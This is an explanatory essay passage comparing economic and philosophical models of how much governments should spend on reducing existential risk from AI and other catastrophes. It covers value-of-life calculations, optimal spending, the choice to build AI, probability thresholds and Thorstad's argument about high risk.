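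In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use this kind of reasoning to argue for more spending. They note that their estimates needn't be perfectly accurate, because it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value. This partly answers the objection that the estimates are too unreliable for policy, but someone still has to show that the risk exceeds that value.

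### What is it worth to remove a risk of death?

The $10 million in this example is close to what US government agencies use as the "value of a statistical life". Economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay for a slightly lower risk of death or by observing how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

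By the same multiplication, removing a 0.01% risk of death is worth about $1,000 to each person, and removing a 1% risk is worth about $100,000. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) points out that $100,000 is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States, about $85,000. People would have several years to pay it, however, and the paper compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

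Multiplying a 10% risk by a $10 million value of a statistical life gives $1 million per person, which most people could never pay. The formula doesn't work for a risk this large because economists measure the value of a statistical life using risks of around 1 in 10,000. Paying to remove such a small risk barely changes how someone lives. Larger payments force people to give up things they value more, so each additional dollar is harder to part with.

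Suppose a woman expects to spend $2 million over the rest of her life, and an extra dollar would be worth four times as much to her if she had half as much money. If she values small risks at the standard rate, the most she would pay to remove a risk *p* is

$10 million × *p* ÷ (1 + 5*p*).

| Risk removed | Simple multiplication | The most she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
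| 1% | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $667,000 |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.4 million |

The formula is nearly exact up to 1%, but it is 50% too high at 10%, and at 50% it gives more money than she will ever have.

These are prices for reducing a risk, so the size of the reduction matters more than the initial level of risk. Cutting a 10% risk to 9.99% is worth about $1,000 to each person, while cutting a 1% risk to 0.5% is worth about $50,000. Deciding whether a safety programme is worth funding therefore requires an estimate of how much it would reduce the risk, which a p(doom) does not provide.

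### How much should a government spend?

Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a set of measures that the US government could take against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. These include vaccine research, safer laboratories, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people.

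The reduction would therefore lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. At a cautious $7 million per life, saving them is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. With the assumptions they consider more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% annual discount), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

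The 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement, which they support mainly by calling it a low bar. They base the underlying risk on Ord's estimates, which imply about a 1.85% chance of a global catastrophe per decade. If the true risk were ten times lower and the measures removed the same share of it, the benefit would be about $65 billion on their cautious assumptions, far below the cost, and about $805 billion on their preferred assumptions, twice the cost.

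The case for the AI part alone is more robust, because they expect AI safety and governance work to cost no more than $10 billion. On the cautious assumptions, the work would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% per century, spread evenly across decades, the work would need to remove only about 0.15% of the coming decade's risk. At 1% per century it would need to remove 1.5%, and at 0.1% per century about 15%. Ord and his sceptic can both support a programme of this size unless they think the research is nearly useless.

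Jones asks the harder question of how much spending would be best. He assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. He also assumes that at most half of this risk can be removed, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even if nobody cares about future generations, the best policy in his model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%.

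Halving the initial risk to 0.5% lowers the best level of spending to 8.3% of GDP, and doubling it to 2% raises the level to 23.2%. At 0.1%, the best level is zero. Solving his equation for other values shows that spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%, and that the best level for a 10% risk is about 40% of GDP. A tenfold change therefore matters much more at the low end of the scale, where going from 1% to 0.1% cuts the best level from a sixth of GDP to zero, than at the high end.

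In Jones's model, the size of the risk affects optimal spending only through its product with the share of the risk that money can remove. A 1% risk that is half removable therefore justifies the same spending as a 5% risk that is one-tenth removable. If only 20% of the 1% risk is removable, optimal spending falls from 15.8% to 5.9% of GDP.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations with no spending fell to about 13%. These results show how the conclusion depends on the inputs, but not which inputs are right.

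One difficulty for Ord's claim is that his estimate covers a century, while Jones's covers a decade. If the risk is the same in every decade, 10% per century is about 1% per decade, which is Jones's starting point. The sceptic's 1% per century is only about 0.1% per decade, and at that level Jones finds that the best amount to spend is zero. On these assumptions, the sceptic and someone who accepts Ord's estimate should have completely different policies.

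That zero depends heavily on how little Jones expects spending to reduce the risk. In his baseline, $400 billion would cut a 1% risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the cut that Shulman and Thornley expect from their wider set of measures. If a few early safety projects are unusually effective, they could be worth funding at a risk of 0.1%, even though spending several per cent of GDP would not be.

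### Should anyone build it at all?

In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighed the danger of advanced AI against the wealth it might create. He imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a fixed chance of causing extinction in each year that people use it. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ annual growth,

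where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. Jones estimates that this multiple is now about six in the United States, so the highest acceptable risk at the start is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. As people become richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and eventually they should stop.

How soon they should stop depends on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and at 2 it is worth a quarter as much. Jones found the following results with an annual risk of 1%.

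| Risk aversion | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

At an annual risk of 2%, people shouldn't use the AI at all, at any level of risk aversion in the table. Doubling the annual risk from 1% to 2% can reduce 40 years of use to none, so an order-of-magnitude estimate near 1% can't determine whether people should use the AI. If the annual risk were 0.1%, even people with a risk aversion of 2 should use it for about 27 years.

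Jones describes the 1% and 2% as made up for illustration. He also finds an exception to the caution in the lower rows. If AI leads to medical advances that greatly reduce deaths from other causes, people may reasonably accept a much larger risk of extinction, since they would be trading one chance of dying for another. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post that extends his model, allows for economic growth without advanced AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

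Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate the highest risk that a benevolent planner would accept. They assume that AI takes control of the main decisions in society. Either it kills everyone immediately, or consumption grows by 30% a year for ever instead of 1.75%. The planner counts each year's welfare 3% less than the previous year's. The highest acceptable risk is then

1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future with safe AI).

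This comes to 45% with a risk aversion of 1, 0.28% with 1.5, and about 0.001% with 2. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028% for the middle case, but its table and later discussion give 0.28%.) The acceptable risk falls so steeply because, with a risk aversion above 1, the good that consumption can do has an upper limit. If people are close to that limit, even boundless wealth adds too little to be worth risking everyone's life.

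Growiec and Prettner consider a risk aversion of 1.5 realistic, though they warn that nobody knows how to apply individuals' attitudes toward money to the survival of humanity. Raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of about 40,000. For someone with an estimate of 1% or 10%, deciding which risk aversion is right matters far more than refining the estimate.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with a risk aversion of 1, the planner would pay 87.5% of all consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They argue that the planner would pay at least 10% to eliminate the risk even at the bottom of the range of expert opinion, which they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But that calculation assumes an AI takeover and a total risk of about 2%. LeCun's overall estimate is below 0.01%, and in their illustration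 of his view a takeover is very unlikely. We can therefore infer little from the result about what someone who agrees with LeCun should pay today.

### Which conclusions survive a tenfold change?

The next table compares the results for three levels of risk. The rows cover different kinds of risk, so the figures are best compared within a row. The figures in the first row and the 40% in the second are calculated from the published assumptions.

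| Decision | Kind of risk | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the coming decade's risk that $10 billion of AI safety work must remove (Shulman and Thornley, cautious assumptions) | Catastrophe within a century | 0.15% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Best annual spending (Jones) | Extinction in ten years | 40% of GDP | 15.8% of GDP | None |
| Build AI? Risk aversion 1 (Growiec and Prettner) | Immediate extinction after a takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
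| Build AI? Risk aversion 1.5 | Same | No | No | Yes |
| Build AI? Risk aversion 2 | Same | No | No | No |

Ord's comparison of 10% with 1% holds up well in most rows. Both figures justify some safety work, and both lead to the same decision about building AI for a given level of risk aversion. Going from 1% to 0.1% makes more difference. The superforecasters' 0.38% is close to two of the thresholds, 0.24% for spending and 0.28% for building, although it covers a longer period than either.

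### Risks small enough to ignore

People who ignore risks below a fixed probability can use an order-of-magnitude estimate to decide whether to consider a risk at all. The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) defends such a policy in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. If we multiply every probability by what is at stake, a tiny chance of a vast gain can justify almost any sacrifice. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and Monton avoids it by treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero.

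Someone who ignores risks below a threshold of one in a million would disregard a catastrophe with a probability of one in two million but give full weight to one with a probability of one in 200,000. Most published estimates of AI risk are far above that threshold, but Thorstad's estimate for Carlsmith's argument (one in five million) and the public's median estimate (one in 15 million) are below it. For anyone whose estimate is near the threshold, a tenfold error would determine whether they care about the risk or ignore it.

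It also matters which probability people compare with the threshold. The chance of a catastrophe may be 1% while the chance that a particular donation prevents it is one in a billion. Ten million such donations could together reduce the risk by about one percentage point, but if every donor ignores chances below one in a million, nobody will give. A similar problem arises if someone divides a large risk into many tiny ones and ignores each one.

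Petra Kosonen, another philosopher, argues that people who ignore small probabilities can lose money through a series of trades. For example, suppose a woman ignores any chance below one in a million. She owns a ticket that pays $10 billion if a coin lands heads and she then wins a 1 in 600,000 draw. Her overall chance is 1 in 1.2 million, so she treats the ticket as worthless and sells it for a penny. If the coin lands heads, her chance would rise to 1 in 600,000, and she would gladly pay $10,000 to buy the ticket back. She knew from the start that this might happen. Kosonen also argues that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't defeat the case for protecting the distant future.

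Engineers and regulators tolerate failures below some threshold rate, but still try to measure that rate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per year for serious damage to a reactor's core. A steady existential risk of 10% per century is about one in 1,000 per year, ten times the benchmark. A risk of 1% per century roughly matches the benchmark, and 0.1% is about a tenth of it. But damage to a reactor core may kill nobody, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, so a regulator would presumably set a much lower threshold for a risk to everyone.

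Aviation rules are stricter. Regulators expect each type of failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, the risk over a century (about 877,000 hours) would be about 0.09%. By this standard, 10% per century is over 100 times too high and 1% is about 11 times too high, while Fodor's 0.05% would be acceptable. These comparisons can show that people would refuse to fly in a machine as dangerous as they believe AI to be, but not what to do about AI, because a passenger can choose another plane and an aircraft engineer can test the parts.

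### Does a high risk make safety work less valuable?

Bostrom, Ord and others also argue for reducing existential risk on the grounds that enormous numbers of people could live in the future. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad replies that this argument becomes weaker as estimates of the risk rise. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably won't last long, so fewer people are likely to live in the future.

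He starts with a simple model, which he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, and every century has the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, this is four times the value of one century. At 0.1% it is 999 times.

Now suppose people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* for the century itself plus the expected value of everything after it, which together come to *v* ÷ *r*. The gain is therefore

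*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*.

In this model, halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Ord and his sceptic should therefore value the same proportional reduction equally, but neither can claim that it has astronomical value. Reducing the risk by a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, is worth less when the risk is higher.

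Thorstad then supposes that later centuries are more valuable than this one, because they may have more people with better lives. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, as a multiple of this century's value.

| Value of later centuries | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
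| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

If the value of each century grows over time, safety work is worth more, but the increase is far larger for people who think the risk is low than for those who think it is high. Even reducing the risk in every future century may be worth little. If every century has the same value and a 20% risk, lowering that risk to 18% in all of them is worth only five-ninths of the value of one century.

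The main reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity is in a dangerous period and that the risk will drop to a very low level if humanity survives it. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one. Halving this century's risk then adds an expected 100 centuries of human life, compared with half a century if the risk stayed at 20%. If the risk stays at 20% for ten centuries before it drops, the gain is about 14 centuries. Ord expects the risk to fall, so the simple model, which assumes constant risk, doesn't describe his view.

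Thorstad thinks nobody has given good enough evidence for the hypothesis. Advanced AI might end the dangerous period, and *The Economics of p(doom)* mentions that it could develop vaccines or enforce nuclear disarmament. But AI could also help someone design a deadly pathogen, so it isn't clear whether it would make later centuries safer.

However, the hypothesis can matter even to people who aren't confident in it. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the peril lasts only this century, and otherwise expects a 20% risk in every century, should value halving this century's risk at about 10 centuries of human life. That is 20 times the value in the simple model, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the peril is temporary.

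Thorstad's argument also does not affect the case based on people alive today. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the benefits in their cautious calculation would go to Americans alive today. That is about $517 billion, which exceeds the $400 billion cost even if future generations are given no weight.
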